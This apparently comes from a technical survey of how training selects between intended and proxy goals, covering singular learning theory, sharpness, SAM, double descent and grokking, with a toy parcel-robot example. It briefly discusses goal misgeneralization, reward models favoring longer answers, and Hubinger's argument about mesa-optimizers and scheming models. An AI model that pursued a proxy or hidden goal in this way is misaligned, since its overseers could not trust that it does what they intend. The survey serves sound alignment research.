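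Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They studied networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1, and estimated how many weight settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy. The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 300 to 600 images. This supports the volume account for larger datasets, although 600 images is very few.

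Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think training probably does not sample exactly from the posterior, because optimizers distort the probabilities within each low-loss region. They consider a weaker claim more realistic, that the chance of ending up in a region is proportional to its volume. This claim is only about relative odds, and they put the absolute chance of randomly drawing a network that behaves like Pythia 31M, a small language model, at one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. They also suggest that Adam partly cancels the extra volume of simple functions, which would make its simplicity bias weaker than SGD's.

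Even if the volume account is right, it does not specifically favor intended goals. Pakman and colleagues point out that "generalizing well" depends on the test, so it is not a property of the training data. In the digit experiment, the test images came from the same source as the training images, so the results do not cover distribution shift.

A solution's volume also depends on the amount of training data. According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), the solutions that training finds with a small dataset may have the largest volume for that dataset, but adding data changes which solutions have large volumes. Singular learning theory describes how this happens.

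### The free energy formula

Watanabe developed singular learning theory for Bayesian statistics. In this setting, a higher loss makes a network less probable but doesn't rule it out, whereas guess and check rejects any network that makes a mistake. After $n$ examples, the probability of the weights $w$ is proportional to $\varphi(w)\, e^{-nL(w)}$, where $\varphi$ is the prior over weights and $L$ is the average loss per example.

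To compare two solutions, add up this quantity over the region $U$ of weights around each one. For a solution $w^*$ at a low point of the loss, the total is

$$Z = \int_U \varphi(w)\, e^{-nL(w)}\, dw.$$

The free energy of the region is $F = -\log Z$, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. An approximate formula for it takes four steps:

1. Take the loss at the low point out of the integral: $Z = e^{-nL(w^*)} \int_U \varphi(w)\, e^{-n(L(w) - L(w^*))}\, dw$.
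2. In the remaining integral, the exponential is close to 1 where the loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by much less than $1/n$, and close to 0 where it exceeds it by much more. The integral is therefore roughly $V(1/n)$, where $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of weights in the region whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest.
3. For small $\varepsilon$, this volume shrinks as a power of $\varepsilon$, so $V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ and $V(1/n) \approx c\,n^{-\lambda}$.
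4. Take the negative logarithm and drop the constant $-\log c$, which matters little when $n$ is large:

$$F \approx nL(w^*) + \lambda \log n.$$

The first term measures how badly the solution fits the data. The second penalizes complexity and grows much more slowly with $n$.

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC) of the solution. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) begins with a single weight $w$ and the loss $w^2$. The loss is within $\varepsilon$ of zero on an interval of length $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the data fix $d$ weights in this way, $\lambda = d/2$, which gives the penalty $\frac{d}{2}\log n$ of classical statistics. In a neural network $\lambda$ is usually smaller, because many changes to the weights leave the output the same. The parcel robot has two weights, but its data fix only $a + 2b$, so $\lambda = 1/2$.

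Watanabe's exact theorem adds a smaller term in $\log\log n$. As Levine explains, it also implies that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new examples from the same source is about $\lambda/n$. But the theory does not imply that the selected solution implements the intended behavior rather than a shortcut.

For large networks, researchers estimate the LLC by adding noise to gradient descent near the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises. If many nearby weights work almost as well, the loss rises little and the estimate is low. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which introduced the measure, says it is unknown whether the LLC's link to generalization holds outside Bayesian learning.

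The constant dropped in the last step can also matter. Nameplate followers and lamp followers lie on the same line of perfect fits, so they have the same loss and $\lambda$, and the formula cannot distinguish them. The 63% figure comes entirely from how much of the prior lies on each part of the line.

### When a better but more complex solution takes over

Suppose one solution is simple but fits slightly worse. Its loss is higher by $\delta G$ per example, and its LLC is lower by $\delta\lambda$. The difference between its free energy and that of the complex solution is

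$$F_{\text{simple}} - F_{\text{complex}} = n\,\delta G - \delta\lambda \log n.$$

While this is negative, the simple solution is more probable. As the data grow, the first term eventually overtakes the second, at the number of examples $n^*$ for which

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}.$$

With the invented values $\delta\lambda = 50$ and $\delta G = 0.05$, the ratio is 1,000 and $n^*$ is about 9,100. The odds change abruptly near $n^*$, from about 190 to 1 in favor of the simple solution at 9,000 examples to about 3,300 to 1 in favor of the complex one at 9,300.

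These odds leave out the constant terms, which can move the crossover. If the prior gave the simple solution an extra factor of $e^{100}$, the crossover would come at about 11,300 examples.

### The extension to reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the reward a policy earns and the best achievable reward.

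The data are now $n$ episodes, many of which may come from earlier versions of the agent. To estimate the regret of a policy with weights $w$ from these episodes, Elliott and colleagues use a weighted average,

$$G_n(w) = \frac{\rho_1 g_1 + \rho_2 g_2 + \dots + \rho_n g_n}{n},$$

where $g_i$ is the regret in episode $i$. The factor $\rho_i$ is the probability of that episode under $w$, divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. An episode therefore counts for more if the new policy would produce it more often.

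They define a posterior proportional to $\varphi(w)\, e^{-nG_n(w)}$ and prove that the free energy of a region around a solution is again $nG_n + \lambda \log n$, plus smaller terms, where $\lambda$ comes from the shape of the regret. The same crossover follows, with $\delta G$ as the difference in regret and $n$ as the number of episodes.

The proof assumes that no episode the agent could reach has a higher return than the best expected return from its starting point. This holds if actions have fixed consequences and the network can represent an optimal policy, as with the parcel robot. It can fail if chance affects the reward. Suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed reward of 0.4 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The best expected return is 0.5, but an episode in which the gamble succeeds has a return of 1.

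For solutions that are not optimal, the theorem requires a further condition, which limits how much the regret estimate fluctuates near the solution. Elliott and colleagues prove that optimal solutions always satisfy this condition, given the first assumption. A proxy goal that earns less than the maximum reward in training is not optimal, so someone would have to check the condition before applying the crossover to it.

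The theorem also describes the posterior, not SGD. Elliott and colleagues write that the relationship between the posterior and the policies SGD learns is still an open problem. They treat the number of training episodes as a counterpart of $n$ and use the theorem to make predictions, which they tested on an agent in a small gridworld.

### How long a simpler proxy can last

If SGD behaves like the posterior, a proxy goal that is simpler than the intended goal and only slightly worse in training can last until the agent has trained on enough cases that distinguish the two goals.

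Suppose the parcel robot has a larger network that must read the names on the desks, so that following nameplates has an LLC 50 higher than following lamps. A lamp follower loses a reward of 1 whenever the lit lamp is at the wrong desk, so $\delta G$ is the share of deliveries where this happens. The formula then gives these crossovers:

| Share of deliveries with a misplaced lamp | Deliveries before the crossover | Misplaced lamps among them |
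|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,100 | 460 |
| 1% | 54,500 | 550 |
| 0.1% | 671,000 | 670 |
| 0% | no crossover | 0 |

The number of misplaced lamps needed is $\delta\lambda \log n^*$, which changes little even when misplaced lamps become 50 times rarer. Ordinary deliveries raise this number slightly. The maximum-margin theorem also gave distinguishing cases much more influence than ordinary ones, but it required only one such case in the limit of infinite training. Here hundreds are needed, because the simpler rule starts with so much more volume.

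If lamps are never misplaced, $\delta G$ is zero and more data makes the intended goal less likely, because the odds in favor of the simpler rule then grow in proportion to $n^{\delta\lambda}$. If the intended goal were the simpler one, the same effect would favor it.

Elliott and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may be an example of this. They extend the argument to models that learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. If the rule "longer answers are better" is simpler than a real understanding of quality and fits the preference data about as well, the formula predicts that training will favor that rule.

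Predicting what SGD itself will do is difficult even in tiny networks. Levine reduces the coin game to one dimension and asks how likely a two-layer network is to learn "move right" instead of "go to the coin" when the coin is placed randomly in some share of episodes. A theorem gives the answer for linear policies, and it depends on how the input encodes the game. The problem is open for networks of finite width, even those with two hidden neurons.

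### Simplicity in the network's own terms

The LLC measures simplicity by the volume of weights, which depends on how the network is built and need not match how short a goal sounds in words. Suppose the rule is "ignore the lamp", so the lamp's weight $b$ must be zero, and the loss near that point is $b^2$. If the network stores $b$ directly, the LLC is $\lambda = 1/2$. If it stores a number $c$ and computes $b = c^2$, the loss is $c^4$, which is within $\varepsilon$ of zero whenever $c$ is between $-\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. The same rule therefore has half the complexity in the second network.

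"Do what the user wants" is a short phrase because people already know what users and wants are. A network has to compute these from its inputs, and how hard that is depends on its architecture and on what it has already learned. Levine lists as a related open problem whether the solutions with the lowest LLC use mechanisms that people can read from the weights, even in a small network that does modular addition. Anyone who argues from simplicity to goals, including anyone who argues that a scheming model would be simple, therefore has to specify which kind of simplicity they mean.

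Measuring the difference for two particular goals is also hard. Researchers can estimate the LLC only around weights they already have, so they would need one set of weights that implements the intended goal and another that implements the proxy. Training normally produces only one set, and it may not be clear which goal it implements.

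## Measurements of sharpness and double descent in trained networks

Sharpness, which is how fast the loss rises when the trained weights change slightly, is an older and simpler measure than the local learning coefficient. It requires only a trained network and its training data, so researchers have measured it in hundreds of networks and compared it with test error. Researchers found double descent by measuring how test error changes as models grow.

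### Ways to measure sharpness

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that networks generalize better from flat minima. They defined a flat minimum as "a large connected region in weight space where the error ..." (quoted in Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*). They argued that such a solution has a short description because its weights don't need to be very precise.

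Most current measures use the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss $L$ with respect to the weights. Near a minimum, a small change $\delta$ to the weights $w$ raises the loss by about $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$. The usual measures are:

- **Largest eigenvalue of $H$**, written $\lambda_{\max}$. This is the curvature in the steepest direction.
- **Trace of $H$**, the sum of the second derivatives for the individual weights. If every weight receives random noise with standard deviation $\rho$, the loss rises by about $\frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$ on average.
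- **Worst-case loss in a small ball**, $\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \rho} L(w + \delta) - L(w)$. At a minimum, this is about $\frac{\rho^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}$ when $\rho$ is small.

For the parcel robot with the stronger lamp signal, the loss is $(a + 2b - 1)^2$. The trace and largest eigenvalue of its Hessian are both 10 for all weights, so the minimum is equally flat whether the robot follows nameplates or lamps. The same is true of any linear model with squared loss, because its Hessian doesn't depend on the weights. Flatness can distinguish the two robots only if the network has more layers or a different loss.

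### Rescaling the weights

In a network with more layers, sharpness can change while the function stays the same. For example, if a single ReLU neuron has output $v \max(0, ux)$, multiplying $u$ by 10 and dividing $v$ by 10 leaves every output unchanged. If the network has to output 1 when $x = 1$, the squared loss is zero whenever $uv = 1$, and the trace of the Hessian at such a point is $2(u^2 + v^2)$. The trace is 4 when $u = v = 1$ and about 200 when $u = 10$ and $v = 0.1$.

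Dinh and colleagues proved that one can make the largest Hessian eigenvalue of a two-layer ReLU network arbitrarily large in this way, provided the Hessian is not zero to begin with. The volume definition also fails, because every minimum lies in an infinitely large region of nearly constant loss and so counts as equally flat.

This refutes the idea that a network must be flat to generalize well, but it does not show that flat networks can generalize badly. Ordinary training may also never produce such lopsided weights.

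The usual reply is to measure sharpness in a way that rescaling cannot affect. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, changes each weight in proportion to its own size:

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \leq \rho |w_i|} L(w + \delta) - L(w).$$

If both weights of the neuron grow by 1%, the product $uv$ grows by about 2%, whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1.

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. After a classifier fits its training data, further training with the logistic loss keeps increasing its weights, so its measured sharpness falls toward zero even though its predicted classes stay the same. Some researchers therefore normalize the outputs before measuring sharpness.

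### Sharpness and test error in modern networks

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error, with and without normalized outputs. They looked for a strong correlation, measured on a scale from −1 to 1, or, failing that, for evidence that the flattest models generalize well.

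The first experiment used 56 vision transformers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. The models' test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, but the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Without normalization, the flattest models tended to have the highest error, both on ordinary test images and on different kinds of images, such as sketches.

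The next group was 72 versions of CLIP, an image model pretrained on a much larger dataset. Nearly all were fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not predict which models did best on ordinary test images, and the flatter models did consistently worse on shifted images. The learning rate is a likely explanation, because high rates tend to produce flatter solutions but also change more of the pretrained features, which work better on shifted images than the features altered by fine-tuning.

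The test most relevant to questions about goals used BERT, an early language model. Andriushchenko and colleagues took 50 copies that had been fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another and that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. All the copies did about equally well on ordinary test data. They were then tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built so that shortcuts such as word overlap give the wrong answer. On one part of HANS, error ranged from 45% to 95%, so the copies relied on the shortcut to very different degrees despite having the same training data and nearly the same test accuracy. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04.

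Large models often don't fit their training data perfectly, which can distort the measurements. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 400 smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among the convolutional networks, sharpness correlated well with test error within groups that used the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Across groups, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on normalization. Among the transformers, the correlation was as low as −0.68.

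They also studied a model simple enough to solve exactly, in which each weight is the product of two numbers. Adaptive sharpness in this model equals either the sum of the absolute weights or the largest absolute weight, depending on how it is defined. The sum is a good guide to generalization when few inputs matter, and the largest weight is a good guide when many do, so no single definition works for all data.

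### When the flattest networks only memorize

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method designed to find flat solutions. Each step first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ uphill, to a nearby point $\tilde{w}$ where the loss is higher. It then computes the slope at that point and applies it to the original weights:

$$\tilde{w} = w + \rho \frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(\tilde{w}),$$

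where $\eta$ is the learning rate. SAM often improves test accuracy, which many people have taken as evidence for flatness.

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, asked whether the flattest solutions always generalize. Their inputs were lists of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label was the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the trace. For a network $f$ that fits $n$ examples perfectly under squared loss,

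$$\mathrm{tr}(H) = \frac{2}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\nabla_w f(x_i)\|^2.$$

The trace thus depends only on how sensitive the outputs are on the training examples. What the network does with other inputs enters only indirectly, through the weights. Wen and colleagues found three cases, which differ only in small details of a two-layer ReLU network:

| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Result of SAM |
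|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes, given somewhat more than $d$ examples | Generalizes |
| Bias terms in the first layer | No | Fails to generalize |
| Bias terms and a simplified layer normalization | No | Generalizes |

(A bias term is a constant that a neuron adds to its input, and layer normalization rescales the neurons' outputs to a standard size.)

With bias terms, one of the flattest solutions has a separate neuron for each training example. Each neuron is active only for its own example, so the network outputs zero on every input outside the training set. The experiments used $d = 30$ and $n = 100$, so such a network is right on the 100 training inputs and wrong on the other billion or so. Another solution uses four neurons and is right on every input. Both reach the lowest possible trace, $4\sqrt{31}$, or about 22.

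When Wen and colleagues trained this network, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but the flatter solution did much worse on new inputs. The theory makes the same prediction with layer normalization, yet SAM generalized almost perfectly in that case, so something other than flatness must explain its success.

The memorizing network and the four-neuron network tie only when sharpness is measured by the trace. The memorizing network would have much higher adaptive sharpness, because its neurons need large bias terms to output zero on every other input. But Andriushchenko and colleagues used adaptive measures throughout, and those did not predict test error in practice.

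### Regularized networks are often sharper

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, suggest that sharpness reflects the function a network has learned. They trained small networks to separate two rings of points. As they moved the rings closer together, the networks became sharper, although every one still classified all the test points correctly. When the boundary has to fit into a narrower gap, the weights can change less before the network makes errors.

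They then trained image classifiers with different kinds of regularization. Each comparison used ten random seeds, and every method started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order. The table shows their averages for ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. The last column is relative flatness, a measure that layer-wise rescaling does not affect. Despite its name, higher values mean a sharper solution.

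| Training method | Test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added regularization | 72.0% | 58.6% | 35 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 66.3% | 75 |
| Data augmentation | 88.6% | 68.8% | 2,903 |
| Data augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 71.4% | 4,971 |

The flattest networks performed worst, and SAM made networks sharper by this measure. Some of the very high values may be due to imperfect fitting, because the networks trained with data augmentation had only 98% to 99% accuracy on the original training images, and examples that a network has not fitted well add to its measured sharpness. The comparison between the first two rows avoids this problem, since both methods reached essentially 100%. The pattern did not hold on a harder dataset, where SAM alone improved accuracy and gave slightly flatter networks.

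The corrupted images contain noise, blur and similar damage. This is a real distribution shift, but it doesn't make a proxy and the intended feature predict different labels.

### Whether SAM favors intended features

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) studied datasets in which two features predict the label. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and most water birds appear in front of water. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, hair color is correlated with gender.

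After training, a new linear classifier, called a probe, was fitted to the network's last feature layer, using data in which the two features were unrelated. A low probe error means this layer contains the information the probe was trained to predict, whether or not the network used it for its own answers.

| Feature | Probe error after SGD | Probe error after SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: bird | 11.7% | 7.8% |
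| Waterbirds: background | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| CelebA: hair color | 10.9% | 8.7% |
| CelebA: gender | 20.9% | 15.1% |

SAM improved both features in both datasets. If hair color is the intended feature, as it usually is in this benchmark, SAM improved the proxy more than the intended feature.

Springer and colleagues traced the effect in a small network with an easy feature and a hard one. Under SGD, the easy feature soon fits most examples, and their gradients become too small for the network to learn the hard feature from them. SAM first takes an uphill step that reduces the influence of the easy feature, then computes the gradient for the update. Examples that the easy feature already fits therefore keep contributing to the gradient, and the hard feature gets a larger share of each update.

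SAM would help with goals when the intended goal is harder to learn than the proxy and the network would otherwise hardly represent it. SAM by itself does not determine which feature the network uses, so someone would still have to retrain the last layer on cases where the proxy and the intended feature disagree. And because SAM works here through the balance between features, even a clear success would not show that flat solutions favor intended goals.

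### Double descent

In double descent, test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and then falls again. The threshold is the size at which the model can just fit its training data. The textbook account predicts only the first fall and the rise, on the reasoning that small models miss real patterns and large ones fit the noise in their training data. Belkin and colleagues named the effect in 2019, though Wilson traces it to work by Opper three decades earlier.

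Linear regression shows why the peak occurs. Suppose there are $n$ training examples and $p$ inputs, which are independent draws from a standard bell curve, and the labels contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The noise then adds the following amount to the expected test error:

$$\sigma^2 \frac{p}{n - p - 1} \ \text{ if } p < n - 1, \qquad \sigma^2 \frac{n}{p - n - 1} \ \text{ if } p > n + 1.$$

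With 100 training examples, this gives:

| Number of inputs | Test error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | $1.0\,\sigma^2$ |
| 90 | $10\,\sigma^2$ |
| 98 | $98\,\sigma^2$ |
| 102 | $100\,\sigma^2$ |
| 110 | $11\,\sigma^2$ |
| 200 | $1.0\,\sigma^2$ |
| 1,000 | $0.11\,\sigma^2$ |

With exactly 100 inputs, only one set of weights fits the data, and fitting the noise as well can require enormous weights. With more inputs there are many perfect fits, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest norm, which spreads the noise over many small weights. This fit also misses part of the true pattern, so the total error may not keep falling as inputs are added.

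Nakkiran and colleagues extended the experiments to modern deep networks in 2019. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a blog post about that work, illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 1,000, fitted by gradient descent, that passes through every training point and still follows the true curve closely. The explanation is less complete for deep networks. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* attributes the second fall to the implicit bias of SGD, which it says works "for reasons we don't yet understand".

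Nakkiran and colleagues also found double descent over the course of training, where a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as it trains for longer. The effect they saw was stronger when more of the labels were wrong, according to *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026). In *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025), networks showed the effect over training time when some classes of particle collision were much more common than others, but not when the classes were balanced.

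### Hubinger's argument from double descent

*Inductive biases stick around* (evhub, 2019), a post by AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, draws a conclusion about alignment from these experiments. It responds to a common view that inductive bias will stop mattering as AI systems grow. In Bayesian statistics, enough data overwhelms the prior, so one might expect large datasets to overwhelm the inductive bias of large models.

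The argument starts from the fact that every model past the interpolation threshold fits the training data perfectly, so a better fit can't explain why larger models have lower test error. The improvement must come from inductive bias. If SGD's bias is roughly a preference for simplicity, then larger models that fit the data perfectly are simpler than smaller ones. Hubinger was concerned about mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that search for ways to achieve some objective, possibly the wrong one. He regarded them as simple, compressed policies, so a stronger preference for simplicity would make them more likely.

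A commenter on the post, samsamoa, pointed out that the effect disappears if developers stop training once validation error stops improving. Hubinger accepted this, but replied that double descent also suggests that larger models have better inductive biases. Samsamoa saw no sharp change between regimes, and thought that a larger choice of models and better inductive bias both improve performance smoothly as models grow. John Maxwell objected to the word "simple", because SGD may favor smooth functions, while the argument about mesa-optimizers needs functions with short descriptions. A tall square wave, for example, has a short description but isn't smooth.

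Linear regression supports the part of the argument about inductive bias, since the second fall in error does come from the preference for a small norm. It does not support the step to mesa-optimizers. The larger model is simpler only in that its weights are smaller, and the linear regression result does not show whether a policy that searches for ways to achieve an objective would have small weights.

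### Language models and the interpolation threshold

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied to Hubinger that powerful AI systems would have far more data than they could fit. This would put them on the other side of the threshold, where larger models can fit more of the data.

Later measurements support Shah for language model pretraining. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights and estimated how much each could store. On random strings, which can only be memorized, the models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. Double descent appeared when the dataset became larger than a model's capacity.

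They mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model can store about 3.6 gigabytes, so the text is roughly 1,900 times too large. Even compressed tenfold, the text would be nearly 200 times the model's capacity. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, observe that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

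The usual scaling laws, which predict loss from model size and the amount of data, assume that the model sees each text once. This could change as developers run short of text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) expect pretraining to move toward many passes over the same data.

Adding weights or training passes does not automatically lead to a second fall in error. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), language models trained on only 200 million tokens of text eventually got worse on new text if they had too many weights or made too many passes over the data. When the researchers tuned the regularization for each model size, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. Inductive bias mattered a great deal in these experiments, but the useful part came from penalties that the researchers had chosen.

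Fine-tuning often uses far fewer examples than pretraining, so a large model can fit them in many ways. Hubinger's premise is more plausible for fine-tuning, although the model starts from pretrained weights instead of small random ones.

There is also a better argument for his main conclusion than double descent. As with the parcel robot, more examples do not distinguish two goals that call for the same behavior on all of them. This is true even for a model much too small to memorize its data, so inductive bias still matters for such goals at any scale, on either side of the interpolation threshold.

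### What flatness and model size imply for the parcel robot

A two-layer version of the robot shows how a preference for flat solutions would affect goals. The nameplate weight is a product of two numbers, $a = u_1 v_1$, and so is the lamp weight, $b = u_2 v_2$. For each goal, we use the perfect fit with the smallest squared norm, in which the two numbers are equal. The adaptive trace in the last column multiplies each second derivative by the square of its weight.

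| Robot | Squared norm | Trace | Adaptive trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows nameplates | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Follows lamps, lamp signal of 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Follows lamps, lamp signal of 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

When the lamp signal is strong, a preference for small weights favors the lamp, and a preference for a small trace favors the nameplate. When the signal is faint, each preference favors the other goal. This happens because a solution that relies on a large input needs only small weights, but its output changes more when those weights change. Adaptive sharpness does not distinguish between the two goals.

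Predicting a goal from flatness therefore requires knowing which kind of flatness the training method favors and how strongly the network represents each feature. A direct comparison needs two networks that fit the same training data but pursue different goals. The BERT experiment came close to this and found no relation. Work on narrow fine-tuning has since compared solutions by adding noise to them.

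For a similar reason, double descent doesn't determine which goal a network learns. Suppose the original linear robot also has many irrelevant inputs, and its recorded rewards contain some noise. Once the inputs outnumber the training examples, adding more of them reduces the effect of the noise, and the error on new parcels in the first office can fall a second time. But the lamp signal is exactly twice as strong as the nameplate signal in every training delivery, so the minimum-norm fit gives the lamp twice the nameplate's weight, however many other inputs there are. With more inputs, the robot predicts rewards in the first office more accurately but still relies mainly on the lamp. Testing whether larger networks rely more or less on shortcuts requires data in which the shortcut fails, and nearly all double descent curves were measured on test data in which it still works.

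## Experiments on grokking

Grokking experiments follow one network through training, whereas studies of flatness and double descent mostly compare finished networks. The network first fits its training data with one solution, then replaces it with another that also fits the data. In the known cases, a general rule replaces a memorized lookup table. If training can make this switch, it might also replace a proxy goal with the intended one.

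In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered the effect by training small transformers to fill in tables of modular arithmetic. In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so they could learn how the numbers relate to each other only from the table.

In the best-known run, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 got nearly all of that half right in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved for 100,000 steps and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect.

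The delay depended on the amount of data. With larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose together. On one of the tables, when the training set was barely large enough to learn from, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median wait by 40% to 50%. On one complicated operation, the networks memorized the training entries but never generalized, even when trained on 95% of the table.

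### The circuit that performs modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums $a + b$ modulo 113. Its circuit, meaning the internal mechanism that produces the answer, works as follows:

1. It places each number on a circle, with $a$ at the angle $2\pi k a/113$ for some whole number $k$, called a frequency.
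2. It uses trigonometric identities to add the two angles.
3. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(2\pi k(a + b - c)/113)$, which is 1 if $c$ is correct and lower otherwise.
4. It repeats this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

For $100 + 50$ with $k = 1$, the angles are about 319° and 159°. They add up to 478°, or 118° after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle of 37, the correct answer. With a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. This network used five frequencies, and only the right answer scores 1 on all five.

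Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, and removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

They then measured how much the network relied on these frequencies throughout training. For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorized the training examples. Until epoch 9,400, the circuit then grew while the test loss stayed high. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, then removed the memorized answers, and the test loss suddenly fell. The general rule had therefore been developing for about 8,000 epochs before the test loss fell.

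This method does not yet provide an early warning, because the measurements require knowing the finished circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such work, notes that researchers typically derive them after training and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. To track the growth of an intended goal this way, someone would already have to know how the network implements it.

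### Why more data favor the general rule

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason for the switch. With weight decay, the network in effect minimizes

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on the training data} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|^2,$$

where $\|\theta\|$ is the parameter norm and $\alpha$ is the strength of the decay. Once a circuit gets every training example right, it can still lower the first term by scoring the right answers higher, but this usually requires larger weights, which raise the second term. A circuit is more efficient if it reaches the same scores with a smaller norm. Training gradually shifts weight to the more efficient circuit.

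On this account, grokking requires a memorizing circuit that the network learns quickly and a more efficient general circuit that it learns slowly. In a small simulation with both circuits built in, making the general circuit less efficient prevented the switch from memorizing to generalizing. Making both circuits equally fast to learn removed the delay before the network generalized.

A memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store each new example, which increases its norm. A general rule already gives the right answer for new examples, so it doesn't have to change. There should therefore be a critical dataset size above which the general rule is more efficient than memorizing.

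To test this, Varma and colleagues separately measured the parameter norm that memorizing and general circuits needed to produce the same scores. Networks trained on random labels could only memorize, and they needed a larger norm as the dataset grew. Networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric circuit needed the same norm at every dataset size. For both kinds of circuit, the norm varied considerably between random seeds, and the most efficient memorizing circuits needed a smaller norm than some general ones.

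The account also predicted a behavior that no one had reported, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on the full addition table until they had learned the rule, then continued training on a small part of it. Although the networks already got every example in that part right, their accuracy on the rest of the table fell to nearly zero when the part was below a certain size. This threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because changing the strength doesn't change which circuit can produce the same outputs with smaller weights.

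Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of both. This outcome is consistent with the theory but doesn't necessarily follow from it. Varma and colleagues looked for it in 200 runs, with 10 seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least 6 runs showed clear semi-grokking, in which test accuracy rises late and only partway. In one of them it reached 83%.

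### How long the delay lasts

Weight decay also suggests how long the switch should take. At each step it multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\alpha$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so the squared norm shrinks by a fraction of about $2\eta\alpha$. If nothing else affected the norm, going from the memorizing solution's squared norm $V_{\text{mem}}$ to the general solution's $V_{\text{post}}$ would take

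$$\frac{1}{2\eta\alpha} \log \frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}} \ \text{ steps.}$$

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) prove under simplifying assumptions that the delay equals this expression up to a constant factor. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with a learning rate of 0.001 and ten seeds for each strength of weight decay. The last column of the table shows the formula's value for their average norms.

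| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average steps to grok | $V_{\text{mem}}$ | $V_{\text{post}}$ | Steps by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 | 3,900 |
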